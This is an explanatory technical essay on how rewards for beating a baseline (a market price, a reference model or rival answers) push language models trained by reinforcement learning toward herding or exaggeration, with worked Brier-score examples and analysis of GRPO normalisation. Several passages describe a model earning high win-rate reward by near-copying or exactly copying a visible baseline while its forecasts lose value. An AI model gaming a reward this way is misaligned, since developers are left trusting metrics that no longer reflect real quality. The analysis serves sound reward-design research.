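# Herding and exaggeration when AI training rewards beating a reference model

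## Baselines, honest forecasts and the two ways of departing from them

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers shape a language model after its initial training on text. The model produces an answer, a scoring procedure assigns the answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many rewards depend on comparing the model's output with a baseline, which may be a market price, another model's answer, or a consensus forecast (the average or commonly held one). For example, a developer may reward a forecasting model for predicting events more accurately than a prediction market, where people trade contracts on those events, or reward a chat model each time a judge prefers its answer to one from an earlier model.

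A model rewarded for beating a baseline might copy the baseline, or it might disagree with it too much. Copying limits how much the model can lose but rules out winning. Human forecasters face similar incentives. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) describes forecasters who shade their numbers towards the consensus to avoid bad publicity when wrong, and others who exaggerate their differences from it because the single most accurate forecaster gets most of the attention. In an economic model that combines both motives, either motive can prevail, and forecasters are truthful only when the two exactly cancel out.

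### Herding and exaggeration

Herding and exaggeration are both departures from the honest forecast, which states what the forecaster's information supports. Herding means reporting a forecast closer to the consensus or baseline than that information supports, and exaggeration means reporting one further away. Some writers call exaggeration anti-herding or contrarianism.

Example A is a yes-or-no event with a market price of 0.60. The contract pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a trader who thought the chance was exactly 0.60 would expect no gain from buying. For that reason, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, treat the price as the market's consensus belief. A model has some further evidence, and its honest belief is 0.70. "Belief" here can simply mean that seven in ten questions with this price and this evidence come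 true. A report of 0.65 is then herding toward the price, and a report of 0.80 is exaggeration away from it. Distance from the price alone doesn't show whether a model is herding or exaggerating, because a model with no evidence beyond the price should report 0.60.

In Example B, the forecaster predicts a quantity instead of an event, say a company's sales growth in percentage points above or below the consensus. The example uses the normal model from *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006). The consensus is 0, and outcomes follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 10. The forecaster also has a private signal, a noisy reading of the true figure whose errors also have a standard deviation of 10. Here the signal is 10.

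How far should the forecast move? Ottaviani and Sørensen work with precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. Write ν for the precision of the prior (what everyone knows) and τ for the precision of the signal. The honest forecast is a weighted average:

honest forecast = τ/(τ+ν) × signal + ν/(τ+ν) × consensus

Here τ and ν both equal 1/100, so the signal gets a weight of one half and the honest forecast is 5. Precisions add, so the precision after seeing the signal is 2/100, which gives a variance of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7.07.

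Reporting 5 after seeing a 10 is honest, though it can look timid. If the true figure turns out to be 20, honest forecasters with independent signals of this quality will have reported 10 on average, and over many such cases their forecasts will vary less than the outcomes do. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that the popular press often mistakes this pattern for herd behaviour, when noisy information alone produces it. Herding in example B would be a report of 3, say, and exaggeration a report of 8.

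A report of −5 is as far from the consensus as the honest forecast of 5, but in the opposite direction from the signal. A forecaster with no signal who reports 8 also disagrees with the consensus without information to support the disagreement. Exaggeration in the direction of one's own evidence is different because a reader can correct for it. If a reader knows that a forecaster always puts a weight of 0.8 on the signal, they can divide a report of 8 by 0.8 to recover the signal of 10, then work out the honest forecast of 5. (Ottaviani and Sørensen note that rational readers could in principle do this with the exaggerated forecasts their contest model predicts.) The same arithmetic undoes partial herding, but no arithmetic can recover a signal from a random departure from the consensus or an outright copy of it.

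### Proper scores

Whether a forecaster does best by reporting honestly depends on how it is scored. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the modern treatment to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one.

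The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the true chance is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) use this identity in *Foresight Arena* to prove that the score is strictly proper. In example A, the honest report of 0.70 has an expected score of 0.21. Copying the price or exaggerating to 0.80 raises it to 0.22, and reporting 1.00 raises it to 0.30. The Brier score thus penalises herding and exaggeration of the same size equally, and small amounts of either very little. Because the penalty is so small near the optimum, a modest extra incentive from elsewhere in the reward can move the best report a long way.

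Squared error also favors the honest forecast in example B. Reporting 5 gives an expected squared error of 50, while reporting either the consensus of 0 or the raw signal of 10 gives 75.

Developers already train on such scores. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model by Brier score on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and its calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) improved by 30–40%. However, a proper score determines only which report is best, and a training run of finite length may stop short of that report. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model under five strictly proper scores, all of which have the same best report in theory. Average calibration error on held-out questions was 0.110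 before training. Afterwards it ranged from 0.043 under the logarithmic score to 0.095 under a score that concentrates on forecasts near 0.5. The main comparison used one training run per score, so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

### Why "strategic" behaviour needs no strategy

We can explain herding and exaggeration in a language model without referring to what the model wants, whereas economists explain them by what forecasters want. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the core of the usual algorithms as multiplying a score for the output by the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that output more likely. This raises the output's probability if the score is positive and lowers it if the score is negative.

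One common version is group-relative training (GRPO), which scores each sampled answer against the others for the same prompt. Turtel and colleagues use a variant that rewards each forecast with its negative Brier score, then subtracts the group's average reward. Suppose the model samples four forecasts on example A. The table shows their scores.

| Sampled forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average at a 70% chance |
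|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 |
| 0.70 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 |
| 0.80 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 |
| 0.90 | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 |

The training signal from any single question is misleading. Seven times in ten the event happens, and the update then favours 0.90 and works against the honest 0.70. Only the average update over many similar questions favours 0.70 most. Training runs can be long enough for such averages to matter. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling more than 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning for one model.

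The model doesn't need to know that a market exists, or want to beat it, for this process to work. If forecasts shaded towards the market price happen to score above average, training makes them more common, and the same algorithm would make bold forecasts more common under a scoring rule that favoured them. The economist's question of which report scores best still applies, because the answer shows in which direction training pushes.

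Reinforcement learning textbooks also use "baseline" for the average that the algorithm subtracts. Subtracting it steadies the updates, and Lambert shows that subtracting a number that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the expected update unchanged. The model gains nothing by outguessing this average.

### Opponent and anchor

The reference policy causes worse confusion. In this field, a policy is a model that produces outputs, and a reference policy is a fixed one, usually the model from which training started. Training can use it in two ways, which have nearly opposite effects.

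When the reference policy serves as an opponent, it is part of the reward calculation. In *RRC*, a 2026 paper on rewards built from rankings, the reference policy writes a small set of answers to each prompt. A judge model compares the new answer with each of them, and the reward is proportional to the number of reference answers it beats. The model gets no advantage from matching the reference policy's answers, so it is rewarded for departing from them wherever the judge prefers the difference.

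As an anchor, the reference policy sits inside a closeness penalty, a charge for moving the model's output distribution away from it. The standard form, in Lambert, is

reward = score − λ × KL(trained model ‖ reference policy)

where λ sets the size of the charge and KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical. The charge falls on good and bad departures alike. It exists because a model that chases its reward too hard can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well.

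The word "anchor" makes it easy to confuse the roles. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) calls the opponent in a win-rate comparison the "anchor distribution", and *RRC* calls the answers to beat "anchor responses". If a developer reports training a model "against an anchor", readers cannot tell from the phrase whether the model was rewarded for moving away from the anchor or for staying near it.

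A market price can also serve as either opponent or anchor. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use it as an opponent. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests using it as an anchor, by adding a KL term between the model's predictions and the market's to a reward based on outcomes. Example A shows the effect most simply with squared distance in place of KL. If the model is penalized for squared distance from the price of 0.60 at the same rate as for squared error against the outcome, its best report falls from 0.70 to 0.65. The penalty therefore produces herding even though the underlying score is proper. Turtel and colleagues left out the KL penalty because it would have balanced forecast quality against closeness to a reference policy.

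Herding and exaggeration are less precisely defined for written answers, because there is no single scale for measuring how far an essay is from the honest one. They show up less directly, in how varied a model's answers are and how far it overdoes whatever the judge likes.

### The forms a comparative reward can take

Whether a baseline in the reward leads to copying or exaggeration therefore depends on how the reward compares the model with the baseline. Developers can choose among several forms of comparison.

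- They can subtract the baseline's score from the model's, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov do with a market price and *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) does with answers from the starting model.
- They can use a contest reward, which depends only on winning or on rank; if only the closest of the four forecasts in the table won a prize, 0.90 would take it seven times in ten and the honest 0.70 never.
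- They can pay trading profit against a market price, which Gu and colleagues show a forecaster can earn even while being less accurate than the market.
- They can reward a model for looking well informed to an evaluator, or for matching the consensus itself, as when *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) takes market prices as the ground truth in place of noisy outcomes.
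- They can reward the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's, with or without a closeness penalty that ties the model to the very policy it has to beat.

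## Subtracting the baseline's score: when it changes nothing and when it does

The simplest way to reward a model for beating a baseline is to score both with the same proper score and use the difference as the model's reward. In example A, where the market price is 0.60 and the model's honest belief is 0.70, the reward would be the amount by which the model's Brier score improves on the price's. This reward gives the model no reason to exaggerate or herd, as long as gains and losses count equally and the baseline doesn't react to what the model reports.

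### Why the best report stays the same

Write S(p, Y) for the proper score of a report p when the outcome is Y, with higher scores better (for the Brier score, put a minus sign in front). If b is the baseline's forecast, then

reward = S(p, Y) − S(b, Y)

The expected reward is the model's expected score minus the baseline's expected score. If the baseline doesn't depend on the model's forecast p, changing p doesn't affect the baseline's score, so the p that maximises the expected reward also maximises the model's expected score. For a proper score, that p is the honest forecast. This holds whether the baseline is a poor forecast or far better informed than the model.

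In example A the expected improvement in Brier score is

(0.60 − 0.70)² − (p − 0.70)² = 0.01 − (p − 0.70)²

The honest 0.70 earns 0.01. Copying the price earns exactly zero, and so does exaggerating to 0.80. Reporting 1.00 loses 0.08.

Subtracting the baseline's score makes the reward less noisy. Without subtraction, a report of 0.70 scores −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't, a swing of 0.40 due purely to luck. After subtracting the market price's score, the two results are +0.07 and −0.13, which halves the swing. Subtraction also moves the zero point, which matters if the model may decline to answer and receive a reward of zero. Under a plain negative Brier score, declining beats every uncertain forecast. Under the difference, the model gains by answering wherever it has information the market price doesn't reflect.

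The same reasoning justifies subtracting a baseline in policy-gradient algorithms such as GRPO. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so subtracting the same amount from every answer's reward favours none of them.

In group-relative training, the market's score cancels exactly, not just on average. Training subtracts the same market score from the score of every forecast sampled for a question. This lowers the group's average by the same amount, so the gap between each forecast's score and the average is unchanged. A developer using GRPO who replaces a Brier reward with "Brier improvement over the market" will get identical updates.

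Economists reached a version of this result for groups of human forecasters. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposes paying each forecaster according to a score centred on the average payment to all the others. If three forecasters report 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 on example A, each could receive the others' average Brier score minus their own.

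| Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Average at a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.095 | +0.205 | −0.005 |
| 0.70 | +0.010 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| 0.80 | +0.085 | −0.215 | −0.005 |

Each column sums to zero, so the forecasters pay one another and the organiser needs no budget. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* describes the scheme as proper and self-financing. The scheme keeps forecasters honest only if they care only about the size of the payment. Forecasters who also want to finish ahead of a rival should typically push their reports toward 0 or 1, according to *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters*.

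### Counting gains and losses unequally

The result no longer holds if a developer sets negative rewards to zero or counts losses against the market double. A developer might reasonably do the first to encourage bold forecasts, or the second out of concern that the model will do worse than a free public price.

Let k be the weight on losses. In example A, a report above the price gains if the event happens and loses if it doesn't, so the expected reward is

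0.7 × [0.16 − (1 − p)²] − 0.3k × [p² − 0.36]

Setting the slope to zero gives 1.4(1 − p) = 0.6kp, and so

p = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3k)

With k = 1, this gives the honest report of 0.70. The result falls to 0.60 when k reaches 0.28/0.18, or about 1.56. For any larger k, every report above the price scores worse than reporting the price itself.

A report below the price gains when the event doesn't happen, so the weight k applies when it does. The same steps give a best report of 0.7k / (0.7k + 0.3), which is below the price of 0.60 only if k is less than about 0.64. For larger k, the expected reward rises as the report increases toward the price, so the model has no reason to report below it.

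| Weight on losses (k) | Best report above the price | Best report below the price | Best overall | Its expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.112 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.70 | none | 0.70 | 0.010 |
| 1.25 | 0.65 | none | 0.65 | 0.003 |
| 2 | none | none | 0.60 | 0 |

In the first row, with losses ignored, a report of 0.00 has an expected reward of 0.108, barely less than the 0.112 for a report of 1.00. The price of 0.60 is further from 0 than from 1, so a report of 0.00 gains more if the answer is "no" than a report of 1.00 gains if the answer is "yes". At this price, a model whose honest belief is between 0.60 and about 0.69 gets its highest expected reward by reporting 0.00, even though its belief is above the price. Ignoring losses can therefore push a forecast to the opposite extreme from the one the evidence supports, and a reader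 who assumes ordinary exaggeration will wrongly infer that the model's belief is below the price.

Overweighting losses has a simpler effect, which is easiest to see in odds (the chance of yes divided by the chance of no). The price of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, and the honest belief of 0.70 has odds of 2.33, which is 1.56 times as much. If losses count k times as much as gains, with k above 1, the model should copy the price whenever its honest odds are within a factor of k of the market's. Otherwise, it should move its odds toward the market's by that factor. With k = 2 and a price of 0.60, the model copies the price if its belief is between 0.43 and 0.75, and reports 0.82 if its belief is 0.90. A developer who doubles the penalty for losing to the market should therefore expect a model that mostly repeats the market price.

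How much more losses must count than gains before copying the consensus is optimal depends on how strong the evidence is. In example B, the consensus is 0 and the honest forecast is 5. For a forecast just above the consensus, the average gain is about six times the average loss, so copying is optimal only if losses count about six times as much as gains. At k = 2, the best forecast is roughly 3.1, which is herding but not copying. If losses are ignored, the best forecast is roughly 11, beyond the raw signal of 10.

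Rewarding percentage improvement over the market also fails. Suppose the developer divides the model's Brier score on each question by the market's and rewards a low ratio. In example A, the divisor is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so errors count for more if the event happens. The best report rises to 0.84, and even a model with no evidence beyond the price should report 0.77. Dividing by the market's average score over all questions would be harmless, because that number is the same whatever happens on any one question. The reward fails because its divisor depends on the outcome, and the standard form of group-relative training also has such a divisor.

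### Group-relative training and its divisor

GRPO converts each sampled answer's reward into an advantage, the number that determines how strongly the update favours or disfavours that answer. The standard version, which Lambert traces to the DeepSeekMath model, is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group mean is almost the same as the harmless baseline in the proof. The only difference is that it includes the answer's own reward, which multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G for a group of G answers without changing its direction.

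Individual updates can still reinforce bad answers. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoRPO* that if all the answers in a group are bad, the least bad gets a positive advantage. They keep the baseline, which is the group's mean score, from falling below a fixed threshold for correctness. Models trained this way on coding did better on mathematics than models trained with GRPO, and those trained on mathematics did better on coding. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns the best report and the average update, but it shows that a baseline can affect the result of a finite training run.

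The division has a legitimate purpose on mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong and the right answer doesn't change between attempts. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in this setting the division simply gives each problem its own step size, with larger steps for problems the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If one answer in eight is correct, the division raises its advantage from 0.875 to 2.65. If four in eight are correct, it raises each one's advantage from 0.5 to 1. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO still maximises a quantity that rises with the chance of a correct answer.

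Forecasting questions are different because the same question, with the same evidence, can turn out either way. The first section listed four sampled forecasts for example A, with their rewards relative to the group average. Dividing those rewards by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't, gives the following.

| Sampled forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average at a 70% chance | Average without the division |
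|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −1.50 | +1.28 | −0.66 | +0.005 |
| 0.70 | −0.26 | +0.51 | −0.03 | +0.015 |
| 0.80 | +0.62 | −0.39 | +0.32 | +0.005 |
| 0.90 | +1.14 | −1.40 | +0.38 | −0.025 |

Before the division, the honest 0.70 had the highest average and 0.90 the lowest. Afterward, 0.90 has the highest, and training would make 0.70 slightly less common. Overconfident forecasts do badly mainly because they lose heavily when the likely event fails to happen. In those cases the rewards are most spread out and the divisor is largest, so the division shrinks the losses more than it shrinks the gains when the event happens. For these four forecasts, the update behaves as if the event had an 87% chance.

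### The overconfidence experiments

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, isolated this effect by training models to state probabilities, rewarding them with the logarithmic score, and changing only how the algorithm computes the advantage. Their first test used 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of yes answers. A simple stand-in for a language model only chose one of 99 probabilities for each category. In the second test, they asked Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, how likely it was that suppressing a given gene with the gene-editing tool CRISPR would have a strong effect on a cell. The outcomes came from an existing laboratory experiment, and the test questions involved genes that the model had not seen in training.

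They compared four versions of the advantage. RLOO and PPO are two other common training algorithms.

| Algorithm | Advantage | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, CRISPR data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | (reward − group mean) / (standard deviation + ε) | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | reward − group mean | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | reward − mean of the other answers' rewards | 0.002 | 0.040 |
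| PPO | reward − a learned estimate of the expected reward | 0.005 | 0.038 |

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On the artificial data, standard GRPO ended up reporting the highest available probability for every category with a true rate above one half and the lowest for every category below it. Removing the division fixed this. All four methods had almost the same accuracy, counting a forecast as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the exaggeration.

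The CRISPR gap is somewhat larger than a careful developer would see, because a careful developer would have stopped training GRPO when its score on validation data began to fall. That happened early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the same late checkpoint as the others to see where it converged.

Their analysis also explains why the forecasts go all the way to the extremes. The division weights the two outcomes by roughly 1/σ₁ and 1/σ₀, where σ₁ is the typical spread of rewards within a group when the event happens and σ₀ is the spread when it doesn't. If the model's forecasts are spread evenly over all probabilities, the two spreads are about equal and the distortion is small. Once the forecasts cluster above one half, σ₀ exceeds σ₁ and overconfident forecasts start to get too much credit, which moves the cluster up and widens the gap between σ₀ and σ₁.

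A short calculation shows that nothing stops this loop. For forecasts tightly clustered around p, the Brier score's spread is proportional to 1 − p if the event happens and to p if it doesn't. The weighted update therefore aims at

honest odds × p/(1 − p)

The second factor is the odds that the model already reports. If the honest odds are 2.33, as in example A, the target is always 2.33 times the model's current odds, so the report stops changing only at certainty. The logarithmic score has the same problem because it has the same ratio of spreads.

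This bias pushes the forecast away from 50%, whether the market price is above or below the forecast. In example A, it looks like exaggeration away from the price. If the price were 0.90 and the honest belief 0.70, the same bias would move the forecast toward the price and look like herding.

### Later evidence on the division

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote the best follow-up, *AlphaBet*. They trained a 106-billion-parameter model to search news archives and forecast the answers to Polymarket questions. They prove that subtracting the group mean preserves the direction of the average update for any proper score and any number of possible outcomes. They also prove that, in large groups, dividing by the standard deviation changes the target unless the spread of scores is the same under every outcome.

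Their experiment supports this. The Brier score for several outcomes, which runs from 0 to 2, was 0.763 after training with the division and 0.673 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division had made the forecasts worse. Some of that gap comes from invalid forecasts, which numbered 121 of 3,188 with the division and only 3 without it. However, a second pair of runs, rewarded with the logarithmic score, had few invalid forecasts and a gap about as large (0.779 with the division, 0.687 without). Accuracy again did not differ significantly.

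Ye and colleagues also note that with more than two outcomes, the division can flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes instead of sharpening it, depending on which outcomes have the widest spread. The forecasts in their own runs did sharpen. The proof assumes that every forecast in a group rests on the same evidence, which isn't true of a model that runs its own searches.

Other work is consistent with this. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found that 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90% when they divided by the spread, compared with 7.9% when they didn't. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) derives the same inverse-spread weights for image generators. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026)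 drops the division when it trains on a Brier reward.

None of this is a reason to remove the division from mathematics training. Ge and colleagues found that it helped a model of 1.5 billion parameters and made no measurable difference at 7 billion. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model scored about the same on school mathematics when trained without the division and an adjustment for answer length (0.529 and 0.544 in two runs) as it did with them (0.526). The division is a problem when the outcome is uncertain even given everything the model can know, as in nearly all forecasting.

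### Baselines that respond to the model's own output

The invariance proof assumes that the baseline's score is fixed, so it fails if the model's report can change that score. Suppose that in example A the baseline is the average of four forecasts, three of them at 0.60 and the fourth the model's own. Raising the report toward 0.70 improves the model's score, but it also improves the baseline's, so the best report is 0.68 rather than 0.70. If the baseline is instead a market price that moves halfway toward the model's published forecast before the developer records it, the best report drops to 0.667. In both cases, a reward that looks proper causes mild herding. The developer can avoid this by recording the price before the model reports and leaving the model's forecast out of the average.

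Sometimes the dependence is useful. Consider a model that picks "yes" with probability p and earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In example A, raising p always increases the expected reward, so training pushes p to 1. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts the model's own probability for the answer it picked. A correct "yes" then earns 1 − p and a wrong one earns −p, so confident answers gain little when right and lose a lot when wrong. The average update becomes proportional to 0.7 − p, so training stops at the honest forecast, p = 0.7. The subtracted number differs between "yes" and "no", so its effect doesn't average out, and it turns a reward for accuracy into the Brier score.

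In group-relative training, subtracting the group mean does harm when the reward for one answer depends on the other answers in its group. Developers use such rewards to keep a model's answers varied, for example by adding a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) work out the effect in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. An answer that differs from the others raises their bonuses as well as its own. The correct update would credit it for both effects, but in a group of K, GRPO subtracts 1/(K − 1) of the others' total gain, so the update favors answers that beat the rest of their group. In a group of two, both answers get the same bonus for differing, so it cancels completely. The update keeps a third of the bonus's proper weight in a group of four and three-sevenths in a group of eight, and it stays below half at any group size.

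The effect can be large. Suppose a developer wants a model's answers to a survey question to match a population that splits 70 to 30, and gives each sampled answer a reward of twice its target share minus the fraction of the other answers in its group that match it. The group's average reward is highest when the model's answers split 70 to 30. But according to Gao and colleagues' formula, GRPO with groups of two or four trains the model to give the majority answer 100% of the time. With groups of eight the share is about 97%, and with an unlimited group size it is still 90%.

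They predicted this collapse before testing it on a nine-billion-parameter model with real survey questions and two samples per question. GRPO raised the squared error against human opinion from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Their corrected version, which credits each answer with the change it makes to the whole group's average reward, lowered the error to 0.08. The correction needs no extra model calls when rewards come from comparing pairs of answers, but it needs one extra call per answer when a judge scores the whole group at once.

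## Rewards for winning or ranking first

A contest reward depends only on winning or on rank, so a narrow win gets the same reward as a wide one. Unlike the score differences in the previous section, contest rewards rarely make the honest forecast the best report. How the best report differs from the honest forecast depends on how many opponents the model has and whether it can see their answers. The model does best by exaggerating when it has many opponents whose answers it can't see, and by almost copying the baseline when that is its only opponent, its answer is visible, and the quantity is like the one in example B.

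### Many hidden rivals

Ottaviani and Sørensen analyse a winner-take-all contest with a very large number of forecasters. All of them know the consensus, and each also has a private signal of the same quality. They submit forecasts simultaneously, and the closest to the outcome wins a prize whose size grows with the number of entrants. With so many entrants, some forecasts always land exactly on the outcome, so a forecaster wins only by being exactly right and then splits the prize with everyone else who is. The expected payoff from reporting c after seeing signal s is

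payoff = q(c | s) / g(c | c)

Here q(c | s) is the probability the forecaster assigns to the outcome c. The denominator, g(c | c), measures how many rivals will have reported c if the outcome is c.

In example B, the consensus is 0, the signal is 10 and the honest forecast is 5. If all the rivals are honest, fewer of them are right when the outcome is far from 0, because honest forecasters give some weight to the consensus. A forecaster who moves slightly above 5 is almost as likely to be right, because the bell curve of likely outcomes is flat at its peak, but the number of rivals sharing the prize starts to fall immediately. Honesty therefore can't be an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The best reply to honest rivals here is to report the raw signal of 10. An outcome of 10 is 22% less likely than an outcome of 5, but 31% fewer rivals would be right, so the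 expected prize is 13% larger.

If all the rivals reported their raw signals, the crowding near the consensus would disappear and the best reply would be the honest 5. The equilibrium lies between these cases. If everyone puts weight C on their signal and the rest on the consensus, no forecaster gains by deviating when νC² + τC = τ, where τ is the precision of the signal and ν the precision of the prior. The solution is

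C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

In example B the two precisions are equal, so C is 0.618 and the forecast is 6.18. Exaggerating this much raises the expected squared error only from 50 to 51.4. The incentive to exaggerate is also weak once everyone else does it, since a forecaster who stayed honest would lose only about 1% of the expected prize.

The distortion is much larger when the signal is poor. The next table shows this for signals of different quality, using the same prior as example B.

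| Standard deviation of the signal's error | Honest weight on the signal | Contest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Forecasters with the poorest signal should move almost three times as far from the consensus as their evidence supports. When evidence is strong, honest forecasts are already spread out around the truth, so forecasters have little reason to exaggerate to stand out. A developer who rewards only the best forecast in a large field should therefore expect the most exaggeration on questions where forecasters know least.

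### Rivals who all have the same information

The formula assumes that each forecaster knows something the others don't. This assumption fits poorly when several answers are sampled from one model on one prompt, because they all rest on the same evidence. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) studies forecasters who agree completely about how likely each outcome is. In the paper's model, the forecasters who name the correct figure share a fixed amount of publicity.

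If forecasters care only about publicity, their forecasts spread out until they match the distribution of outcomes. Suppose two figures each have a 10% chance of being right, but one attracts 5% of the forecasters and the other attracts 15%. Forecasters at the crowded figure would do better by switching to the other, and the switching stops only when each figure's share of forecasters equals its probability. In example B without private signals, forecasts would follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 10, even though every forecaster's honest forecast is 0. Their average squared error would be 200, twice that of a forecaster who copied the consensus. The two contest models agree here, because Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula gives the same spread as private signals become uninformative.

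An individual forecast from such a contest is almost useless, and a reader can't correct it, because its distance from the consensus reflects no evidence. The average of the forecasts is still informative. Laster and colleagues show that it remains unbiased if the distribution of outcomes is symmetric. They also show that paying for accuracy as well as publicity draws the forecasts back toward the centre. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) reports evidence of such strategic spreading in surveys of professional forecasters.

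Adding a third player to a two-player contest can be enough to turn clustering into disagreement. *Toetjes na*, by Ferguson and Genest, analyzes a game in which equally informed players guess a number in turn, each hearing the earlier guesses. With two players, the first guesses the median and the second guesses right beside it, so each wins half the time. With three players and a bell curve like the one in example B, the first two guess about −6.5 and +6.5. Each of them wins 37% of the time, and the third player wins 26%.

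### One visible baseline

A model trained to beat a published consensus is like the second player, but it also has its own evidence. Statisticians call this second guessing. *Optimal Strategies for Second Guessers* (Steele and Zidek, 1980) derives the best rule for a player who hears an adversary's guess and then tries to come closer to the truth. The second guesser should decide whether the truth is more likely to be above or below the first guess, then report a number slightly to that side of the first guess.

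In example B the baseline is 0, and the model's distribution for the outcome is centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 7.07. A report above 0 wins if the outcome is more than half the report, because the outcome is then closer to the report than to 0. A smaller positive report therefore wins more often.

| Report | Chance of beating the baseline | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 76% | 75 |
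| 3 | 69% | 54 |
| 5 (honest) | 64% | 50 |
| 8 | 56% | 59 |
| 10 | 50% | 75 |

The near-copy wins most often and has about the same expected error as the baseline. Over all the signals the model might receive, near-copying wins 75% of the time and honest reporting 65%, but near-copying doubles the average squared error from 50 to 100. A developer who tracked only the win rate would think the model was improving while its forecasts lost nearly all their value. Each report would still show whether the evidence pointed up or down, but not how strongly.

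Ferguson and Genest give the classic version of the result, in which two people see an object and guess its weight. Their hunches are equally good, independent and symmetric around the true weight. If the second person guesses slightly above or below the first guess, in the direction of their own hunch, they win three times in four. Half the time, the two hunches fall on opposite sides of the true weight, and the second guesser always wins. When both fall on the same side, the second guesser wins only if their own hunch was closer.

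The advantage can be even larger when forecasters predict several quantities and the smallest overall distance wins. *Success probabilities for second guessers* proves that this tactic's lowest possible success rate is three quarters when guesses are scattered evenly in all directions around the truth. For some distributions, the rate approaches 100% as the number of quantities grows. With many quantities, two independent sets of errors usually point in nearly perpendicular directions, so a tiny step from the first guess toward the second nearly always reduces the error. A model asked to beat a published forecast of 50 economic indicators might therefore win almost every time by moving each number very slightly toward its own estimate.

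The model's best strategy also depends on how the developer scores ties. If a tie earns nothing or half a win, the model should move slightly off the baseline. If the developer rewards doing "at least as well as the baseline", the model can earn the reward every time by copying the baseline exactly.

Hiding the baseline removes most of the incentive to copy it. In example B, if the model faces one honest rival with an independent signal of the same quality and submits its forecast without seeing the rival's, its best report is about 5.3, a slight exaggeration. A developer who must use a contest reward with one opponent would do better to keep the opponent's answer out of the prompt, although a model can often guess a well-known consensus anyway.

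### Contests over yes-or-no events

Suppose that in example A, where the price is 0.60 and the model's honest belief is 0.70, the reward is 1 if the model's Brier score beats the price's and 0 otherwise. Any report above 0.60 beats the price if the event happens and loses to it if it doesn't. Given the model's belief, reports of 0.61, 0.70 and 1.00 therefore all have a 70% chance of winning. Because they earn the same expected reward, how far above the price the model reports will depend on other factors, such as a closeness penalty or the model's behavior before this training.

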